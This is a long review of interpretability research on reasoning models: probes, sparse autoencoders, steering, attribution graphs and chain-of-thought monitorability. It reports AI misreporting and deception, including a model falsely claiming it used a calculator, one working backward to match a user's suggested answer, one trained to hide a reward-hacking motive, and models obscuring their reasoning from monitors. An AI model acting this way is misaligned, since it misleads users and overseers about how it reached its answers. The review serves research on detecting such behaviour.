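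A ratio of about two to one doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. A "wait" is some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the response, but not that its leaning changed at that word. When the researchers looked for shifts within ten steps of a change of course, the results differed between models and datasets.

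In one trace, the text and the probe did shift together. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 wrote about a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to C.

### Stopping early

Probe confidence was also well calibrated on R1. Predictions with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. A system can therefore stop the model once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and use the probe's prediction as the answer. The threshold for R1 in this table is 95%.

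| Questions | Tokens saved, R1 | Tokens saved, gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy relative to the full trace, R1 | Accuracy relative to the full trace, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

With a threshold of 80% on GPQA, R1 saved 50% of its tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. The abstract mentions savings of up to 80% on MMLU, but the paper's results support 68%.

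These savings show that much of the text was unnecessary for the answer on average, but not that the model's final answer was already fixed in each case. On MMLU, stopping early reduced R1's accuracy by about 3%, so some of the later text corrected answers in which the probe was already confident.

### Decodable is not the same as decided

A probe for the final answer may instead detect the next word the model will write, which can be the final answer or an option the model then rejects.

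Han and colleagues separated the final answer from the name about to be written by using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B had to choose between several named candidates. The model wrote out its steps as ordinary text, with its thinking mode off. The researchers took activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 97% of the time (23% by guessing) and the second 22% (19% by guessing). In the model's conclusion, accuracy for the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 86% one token before, and 39% two tokens after.

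The researchers also checked that the second probe could have found a signal by adding a trace of the right candidate to the activations, at a tenth of full strength. Accuracy rose to 32%. The model could still have represented its answer in a form this probe cannot read.

The result does not carry over to the setting of *Reasoning Theater*. The same team ran an attention probe over Qwen3-8B's thinking on MMLU and compared it with always guessing the most common letter. The probe did better by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the gain for the final answer was 40 points. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and positions, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly. On MMLU, then, early predictions of the final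 answer are not just predictions of the next word, but this has to be checked for each task.

Even a probe that detects the final answer may not show what the model would say if it had to answer immediately. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, probes read the carried digits better at the prompt than during the chain of thought. But the answer the model gave when asked directly kept changing, and usually became consistently correct only near the end of the chain. Activations can also contain an answer that the model never gives. Mehrafarin and colleagues recovered correct answers from the activations of chains that ended in wrong ones (*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 2026).

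It seems reasonable to say that a model has decided on an answer only if it would give that answer now, would keep giving it at later points, and would not change it in response to what it writes next. *Reasoning Theater* has good evidence for the first condition, because forced answering agrees with the probes on easy questions. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from other work.

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. To test the boundary on AIME problems, they altered 20% of the numbers in the text before it and dropped everything after it, and the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they instead left the text up to the boundary intact and altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept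 its answer in 95% of cases.

However, the model kept its answer in only 72% of cases when half of the later numbers were altered. Text after the boundary can therefore change the answer if enough of it is wrong, so the researchers' description of this text as "epiphenomenal" is too strong. Their test also forces the model to answer at a point where it might have kept deliberating, as they acknowledge.

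Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on difficulty. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The smaller role of difficulty seems to conflict with the difference between MMLU and GPQA in *Reasoning Theater*, but Scalena and colleagues excluded the questions on which reasoning is most likely to be performative, those that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought.

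Other researchers changed the activations to test whether the early signal affects the outcome. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the final answer from activations before the chain of thought, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the models' answers. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a model's decision to call an external tool. They flipped 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice.

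These experiments show that early activations can influence the outcome, which a probe alone cannot show. But later reasoning may still override that influence. The low end of the range, 7%, suggests that in some settings pushing activations in this direction is usually not enough to change the decision.

### What happens after an injected error

Inserting an error into the text is another way to test whether the text matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

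The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy on the dataset in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
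| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on tasks the model found harder. The same held within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were constant. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain of thought has little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model, and that the model comes to depend on it as the task gets harder.

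In the statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%. But the type can matter more than this suggests. On multistep arithmetic, 64.5% of numerical errors led to wrong answers, compared with 18.6% of verbal ones. Two human annotators found that the automatic labels exaggerated the damage on BBH. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% based on the labels. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

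R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, doesn't follow the pattern. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. But they altered the steps it wrote after its thinking section. If that section was still in the input, the model could have copied the right answer from it, and the result would be weak evidence of whether the model relies on its chain of thought.

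Jia and Mu then trained probes on Gemma's activations just before, at and after the altered step. The best probe predicted with 86% accuracy whether the error would lead to a wrong answer. Always predicting a correct answer would be right about 72% of the time in the main dataset. The activations therefore contain some information about how the model will handle an error before it does so.

A probe's results depend on the quality of its labels, however. Jia and Mu first sorted the three outcomes with keyword rules, and a probe predicted those labels with 99.9% accuracy, but it had partly learned to recognise which kind of error they had inserted. With labels from a language model, accuracy fell to 75%. Against human labels, their probe for ignored errors was right 67% of the time, while always answering "ignored" would have scored 61%. Pushing activations along the probes' directions also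 had little effect. One direction changed nothing, and a combination of eight corrected 14 of 57 continuations that would otherwise have followed the error.

### Are injected errors a fair test?

All of these errors are off-policy edits, and Macar and colleagues found that models in their blackmail scenario ignored such edits more often than sentences they might have written themselves. Jia and Mu agree that no model would spontaneously write "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus" in the middle of its reasoning, but they reply that models increasingly receive text they did not write, such as search results, tool output and other AI agents' reasoning. They also found that continuations with wrong answers repeated more of the inserted words than other continuations did, which suggests that the model adopted the error rather than failing by coincidence.

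This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of how models handle false input, but a weaker one of the word "decorative". If Gemma recovers from a step saying that 6 × 7 is 45, it has another way to get 42, but it may still have used the written 42 in the original trace.

The opposite problem arises on hard tasks, where a model that can barely reach the answer may fail after any disruption, even one with no false content. Comparing each inserted error with a harmless rewording at the same point would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. The difficulty pattern is probably real, since it appears across subjects and in two models. But the percentages depend on the kind of edit, so they aren't a general measure of how much a model relies on its text.

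### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the activations show which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and check the answer in each part, and trained small probes on the activations at each part's last token.

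On MATH, the probes were right 80% to 89% of the time for six reasoning models. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "correct" would have been right for 68% to 84% of the intermediate answers in the training data for the five models with published counts. The ranking score used in *Why2Speak*, which doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers, was 0.84 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The probes were well calibrated, with predicted probabilities usually within 10 percentage points of the actual rates.

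For that model, probes transferred well between two mathematics datasets. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The MATH probe scored 0.76 on AIME problems, but its probabilities were off by 28 points on average. Both probes transferred poorly to logic puzzles, where the MATH probe scored 0.63 and the GSM8K probe scored 0.56, although even a probe trained on the puzzles scored only 0.67.

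Some of the signal was present before the model wrote the intermediate answer. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The early figures are hard to interpret because always guessing "correct" would score higher than 65%. A probe could also score well by detecting which questions are easy, without detecting anything about the particular attempt. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would show whether the probe detects more than the question's difficulty.

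The probes were still useful for ending reasoning early. Stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer with a predicted probability of being correct above 85% saved 24% of the tokens on MATH and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without early stopping, the model kept checking answers after the probe could already predict from its activations that they were probably right.

### Which steps matter

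Readers are poor at picking out the important steps of a trace from its text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested whether these steps can be identified better from activations. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. They removed steps one by one, leaving a step out only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained fairly probable.

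They tried different orders of removal. An order based on gradient estimates of each step's influence left 23% to 28% of the steps on a large set of competition problems, depending on the model. An order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the text left 32% to 41%. A random order left 24% to 32%, so the gradient order was only slightly better than chance and Gemini's was worse than chance.

The researchers then used the gradient method to label steps and trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes reached at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probes used only activations from the step and the text before it, so they predicted a step's importance before the model had written the later steps that would depend on it. Gemini, given the same text, reached at most 60%.

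The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled steps and Gemini was given none. Classifiers trained on simpler representations of the text scored between the two. Du and colleagues found a similar advantage for trained predictors, though they used a different measure of importance.

The transfer results are more surprising. The researchers had one model read another model's trace, then trained a probe on the reading model's activations to predict which steps mattered to the model that wrote it. This probe did as well as one trained on the writing model's own activations. The information must therefore be in the text rather than private to the model that wrote it, though extracting it takes a language model and a trained probe. This is the best way to understand the paper's claim that activations contain more information than tokens, since a model's weights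 and the tokens it has read fully determine its activations.

### What no earlier probe could read

Activations are most useful when the text states something late or not at all. They can show which answer a model favours while it is still listing the options, how confident it is, and whether an intermediate result is likely to be right. Unlike resampling, a trained probe can do this during generation with almost no extra compute. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. In the Python example, the probe detected the move from B to C, but only the text explained that the move was due to a difference between two versions of the language.

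The text also contains results that the model had not computed earlier. On GPQA, probes and forced answering could barely predict R1's final answer at the start of its reasoning. Part of this could be a failure of the methods, but the limit on serial steps gives a reason to expect it. If a problem needs more serial steps than the model can perform in one forward pass, no activation can contain the answer until the model has written some of the steps.

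Random sampling also limits how accurately even a perfect probe can predict the answer. Suppose that at some point in the trace about the number 66666, 55 of 100 continuations would give the answer 20 and 45 would give 19. The best probe at that point would predict 20 and be wrong 45% of the time, because the model has not yet sampled the tokens that will decide between them. Once the model has written that it will convert the number to decimal, a probe can take that into account.

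## Features, steering vectors and circuits inside reasoning models

Researchers who don't know what to train a probe to detect can use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of features from activations without labels. Researchers can also push the activations in a chosen direction to see how the generated text changes, or trace how some features activate others.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Let $x$ be the activations at one token position in one layer. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of feature strengths $h$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. Training minimises

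$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which keeps the number of active features small. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is most active and name it.

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the first SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. The company found features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking. But a feature that responded only to the word "wait" would be active in many of the same passages as a backtracking feature, so a list of example passages can't show whether a feature represents backtracking or just the word.

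### Backtracking or the word "wait"?

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, looks for reasoning features by starting from words that reasoning models often use. Other studies compare reasoning traces with ordinary text and keep the features that differ most between the two. Either method could pick out features that track words rather than reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They split the activations during reasoning into two parts:

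$$x=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, which they model as random and spread over $k-1$ other directions. If the SAE has one feature per direction, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each component and deletes any component smaller than that. The expected squared size of what survives from the varied part is at most

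$$b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.2$ and the varied part covers 1,000 directions. The penalty shrinks the cue from 1 to 0.9. The other components are typically only about 0.03 in size, so the penalty sets nearly all of them to zero, leaving less than 0.2% of their total squared size.

This calculation assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own. If checking a result always produced the same pattern of activations, an SAE would keep that pattern as easily as it keeps the pattern for a word. Ma and colleagues tested in two stages whether such patterns exist.

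For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they first took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning traces and web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's typical words into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 combinations with published counts by effect size, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect. One of the SAEs came from Galichin and colleagues' study of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On mathematics, 46 of its 100 features showed a large effect, 31 a smaller one and 23 none.

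An inserted "wait" may itself make a model more likely to backtrack, so a feature that responds to the word could still play a part in backtracking. The second stage is more informative. It tested features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature detected, then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. None of the 248 features tracked reasoning in both tests. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

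The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result would be more convincing if a feature already known to represent something abstract had passed the same test. It still gives good reason to doubt feature names based only on the passages that activate the feature most. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that several features together represent a step of reasoning.

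### Moving features between prompts

Researchers can also test features by copying them from one run to another. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school mathematics problems with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They copied feature strengths from the runs with examples into the runs without, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, copying just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2 in one setting, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. The smaller model showed no reliable benefit.

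Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their conclusion that a chain of thought makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. The copied features could carry information about the format of the examples, which would also make a correct answer more probable.

Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts. The researchers suggest that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and feature 50 in one need not correspond to feature 50 in the other. If the swap mixed features from the two SAEs, the meaning of any copied feature would be unclear.

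*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It compares the features active when a model answers immediately with those active when it writes a chain of thought. Removing only the features common to both had nearly the same effect as removing all the features active during the chain of thought, so the features specific to the chain of thought contributed almost nothing. This fits the evidence that reasoning training mostly reuses mechanisms a model already has. The result doesn't mean the text is unnecessary, because the same features can have different effects when the input contains new intermediate results.

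### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in the activations that makes some behaviour more or less likely. The usual way to find one needs no SAE. Researchers collect activations $D_+$ from passages with the behaviour, such as sentences in which the model backtracks, and activations $D_-$ from passages without it. They take the difference of the two averages and add a multiple of it while the model writes:

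$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}x\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}x,\qquad x'=x+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should produce more backtracking and a negative one less.

Before they steered base models, Venhoff and colleagues extracted steering vectors from models trained on R1's traces in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). The vectors could increase or reduce how often the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or used examples to test an idea. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model Llama 3.1 8B that made R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack but did not make the base model do so. This suggests that training connected an existing direction to a new behaviour.

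More backtracking in the text doesn't imply better reasoning. Steering towards a feature for "wait" could make a model write the word more often without making it check anything. In a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues steered with each of the three features that best separated reasoning from web text and measured the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy on | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
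|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, hardly fits their abstract's description of the changes as minimal. The researchers added twice each feature's highest normal activation, which may simply have disrupted the model. The experiment gives no evidence that these features help with reasoning, but it also can't show what a smaller increase would do.

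Goodfire reports that steering R1 from the first token of its chain of thought failed, and that steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". It gives examples of this rather than success rates. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

As steering strength increases, ordinary models become fixated on the steered concept and then incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its normal behaviour first and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire saw this when steering with a feature for division while R1 answered "What is 1024 times 2?", and in another example with a feature for answering quickly. Goodfire hypothesises that training to recover from failed attempts also helps the model recover from disturbed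 activations. If so, a small response to strong steering would be poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

### Three written calculations

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another on the way to a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method that Lindsey and colleagues used for 36 + 59:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features.
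2. They put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs. They add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the original attention patterns fixed.
3. They calculate how strongly each token and feature influences later features and the output, then discard weak links.
4. They group related features by hand and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

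Lindsey and colleagues applied this to three calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out in steps.

**A faithful calculation.** When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. When the researchers varied an answer suggested by the user, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always arrived at 8 for the root of 64.

**A made-up calculation.** The model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed only a guess, with no sign of a calculation. A calculation could be missing from the graph, which is incomplete, but the claim about the calculator was false either way.

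**The model worked backward from the user's answer.** It had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer and got 4. The model gave 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing these features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model again gave intermediate values that led to them.

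The last case is hard to detect by checking the steps, because 0.8 × 5 is 4 and a cosine can be 0.8. But an auditor could detect it without a graph, by changing the suggested answer and comparing the outputs. The graph also shows that the model worked backward from the suggested result by division. It doesn't show why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this gap by identifying the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token.

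Lindsey and colleagues already suspected what they would find in these three cases. They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to satisfy a reward model's biases and to conceal this motive. One feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. A feature can thus reveal an influence that a model has been trained to leave out of its text, but the researchers already knew about this motive too.

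### Predicting a faulty step from its graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* whether graphs of wrong steps differ systematically from graphs of correct ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a reasoning model because backtracking would have made single steps harder to isolate. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders and built a graph for each step the model wrote. From each graph they calculated summary figures, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the links. They trained a classifier to predict from these figures whether the step was wrong.

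The scores below measure how well each method ranks wrong steps above correct ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how many correct steps each method would flag if it had to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on a different task | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 | 79% |
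| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 | 37% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the classifier would raise far too many false alarms to be useful for checking real traces, and Zhao and colleagues also consider it too computationally intensive for that. Its poor transfer between tasks suggests that errors look different in different tasks. Training the classifier on all three tasks together restored most of its performance.

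The comparison with simpler methods may overstate the graphs' advantage. The study's probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56, whereas other researchers' probes for correct intermediate answers have done much better on other models and tasks. The shape of the graph also mattered least in the classifier. On arithmetic, removing the measures of shape lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those for the strength and influence of features lowered it to 0.88.

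In the most useful result, the researchers repaired a calculation. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, and got 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature. A probe could have flagged these steps, but it would not have identified which part of the computation to change. Two examples are too few to tell how often this would work.

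### From one graph to a whole trace

According to Anthropic, it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even at one hour per graph, one person working full-time would need about two years to analyze the more than 4,000 graphs for an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study.

Explaining even a short response can require several graphs. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spell. The model writes "BOMB", begins to comply, and refuses in the next sentence. The graph for "BOMB" contains separate pathways for the individual letters, which the network never combines into the concept of a bomb. Features for making a bomb become active only after the model writes "To make a bomb". Features for the start of a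 new sentence then help produce "However" and the refusal.

No single graph contains this explanation, because a word in the text linked the stages. The researchers themselves had to decide which tokens to examine and how to connect the graphs. Part of the mechanism was also missing from every graph, because the new-sentence features affected the refusal partly through attention.

SAEs have a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE gives a snapshot of the activations and doesn't trace effects from token to token. A circuit can explain why a token was probable, but a random draw still determined whether the model wrote it. To find out how a different draw would have changed the answer, researchers have to resample.

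One way to reduce the work is to describe only what reasoning training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this by training a small set of features to approximate the difference between the MLPs of a base model and those of its reasoning version:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+\text{adapter}(x)$$

If training changed little, the adapter should need few features. But it describes one forward pass at a time, so researchers need another method, such as resampling, to choose which of the thousands of passes to examine.

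### When the test changes the mechanism

The standard way to test whether part of a computation matters is to change it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) found that such a change can make a model use a different mechanism from the one the researchers wanted to test.

Researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 256 additions with written steps in a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They then changed one number, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. The model followed the changed number only 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. This suggests that the model often doesn't use its written steps.

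To test this conclusion, the researchers controlled where the model attended. They recorded its attention patterns on 20 other additions without any changed numbers, then imposed these patterns on the edited problems. For the second addition in the chain, the results were:

| Attention patterns | Model followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| The model's own response to the edited text | 21.1% |
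| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from normal runs | 73.3% |

The second row shows that copying attention patterns doesn't by itself make the model follow the changed number. With its normal attention, the model mostly used the written number. The edit made it attend elsewhere, so the simple test greatly underestimated how much the model relied on that number in ordinary runs.

The researchers also changed the activations one layer at a time. The model mostly followed changes in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers detect a problem and the attention then shifts. A simpler possible explanation for the failure in late layers is that later positions have already received the original number.

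The altered 611 contradicts the 511 just before it, so a model that compares the two has good reason to ignore the error even if it doesn't recognise that anyone has interfered. The result also comes from one simple task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments that insert errors, including Jia and Mu's. On-policy edits should be less affected because they usually fit the text around them.

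What the model writes after an edit is also an unreliable guide to how it normally calculates, because it may work differently when there is an error to handle. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers read themselves. In 13.3%, it continued with the wrong number but still gave the right sum. In another 10%, it invented a step that made the error look intended. For 252 + 175, one continuation turned a misplaced 500 into "252 + 500 - 325", which does equal 427.

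Interventions inside the network can also make an important feature look unimportant, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that changing a representation can activate a pathway that normally does nothing, which makes an unimportant feature appear to matter.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers put activations into words when they name a feature, and this can be automated. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe each feature from the texts in which it was most active. A language model then used each description to predict how active the feature would be on each token, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For Pythia-2.8B, the average score was 0.056 with worked examples in the prompt and −0.013 without. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were close to zero,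 so the descriptions predicted almost nothing about when the features were active.

Newer methods don't use a list of features. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could give the oracle activations from the middle of a reasoning trace and ask which answer the model favours. Unlike a probe, the oracle doesn't need separate training for each question.

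These methods fall between the two explanation targets because their evidence comes from activations, but their output is text written by another language model. That text can be plausible without being faithful. The oracle might infer the answer from what the activations reveal about the prompt, or fill gaps with its own knowledge. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that such methods could succeed on existing benchmarks without any access to the activations of the model being explained, and that the descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them.

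The oracles' answers therefore need to be compared with those of a reader that sees only the text, because if that reader does equally well, the activations have added nothing. Karvonen and colleagues used a stronger test, in which the information was absent from the prompt. They tested the oracles on models that had learned particular facts or harmful tendencies through fine-tuning, and the oracles recovered some of this information from the activations. This is good evidence that the oracles can read internal information, but it doesn't guarantee that their answer to a new question is true, especially when nobody knows what the model has learned.

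Another possible check is to have a second network reconstruct the activations from the sentence. An accurate reconstruction would show that the sentence preserves much of the information in them. But if the two networks train together, they could develop a private code that a human reader would misunderstand, such as writing every number ten too high. Paraphrasing the sentence before the reconstruction would help detect such a code.

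None of these checks shows that the model used the information. To show that, researchers need a prediction about the model's behaviour. In the cosine example, an oracle might write that the model divides the suggested answer by 5. If this is right, changing the suggested answer from 4 to 3 should change the written cosine from 0.8 to 0.6.

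## Reasoning that needs no written steps

A model has to write down its reasoning only when a problem needs more serial steps than its activations can perform alone. As models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, their text explains less of what they do, even if every sentence they write is faithful.

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere published a position paper that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that researchers once expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where people could judge them only by their behaviour. He considers it lucky that language models put their reasoning into words instead. The position paper also asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are, as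 Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

### Monitorability at the end of 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict particular properties of a model's behaviour. This asks for less than faithfulness does, because the monitor has to get one fact right and doesn't have to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

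- **Intervention:** Researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** The output has a property that researchers can check, such as code that cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

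The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that the evaluations could identify simple models that researchers had trained to obscure their chains of thought.

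The first results were fairly reassuring. Monitors given the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final outputs, and longer chains were easier to monitor. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose slightly at first and then hardly changed.

In a third experiment, with less reassuring results, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small model's extra computation and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". The large model was probably harder to monitor because a larger network does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in the activations. OpenAI trained each model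 only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Researchers express it as a time horizon, in three steps:

1. They collect problems and record or estimate how long people need for each.
2. They have the model answer immediately, and correct its score for lucky guesses.
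3. They fit a curve of success against human time and find the time at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

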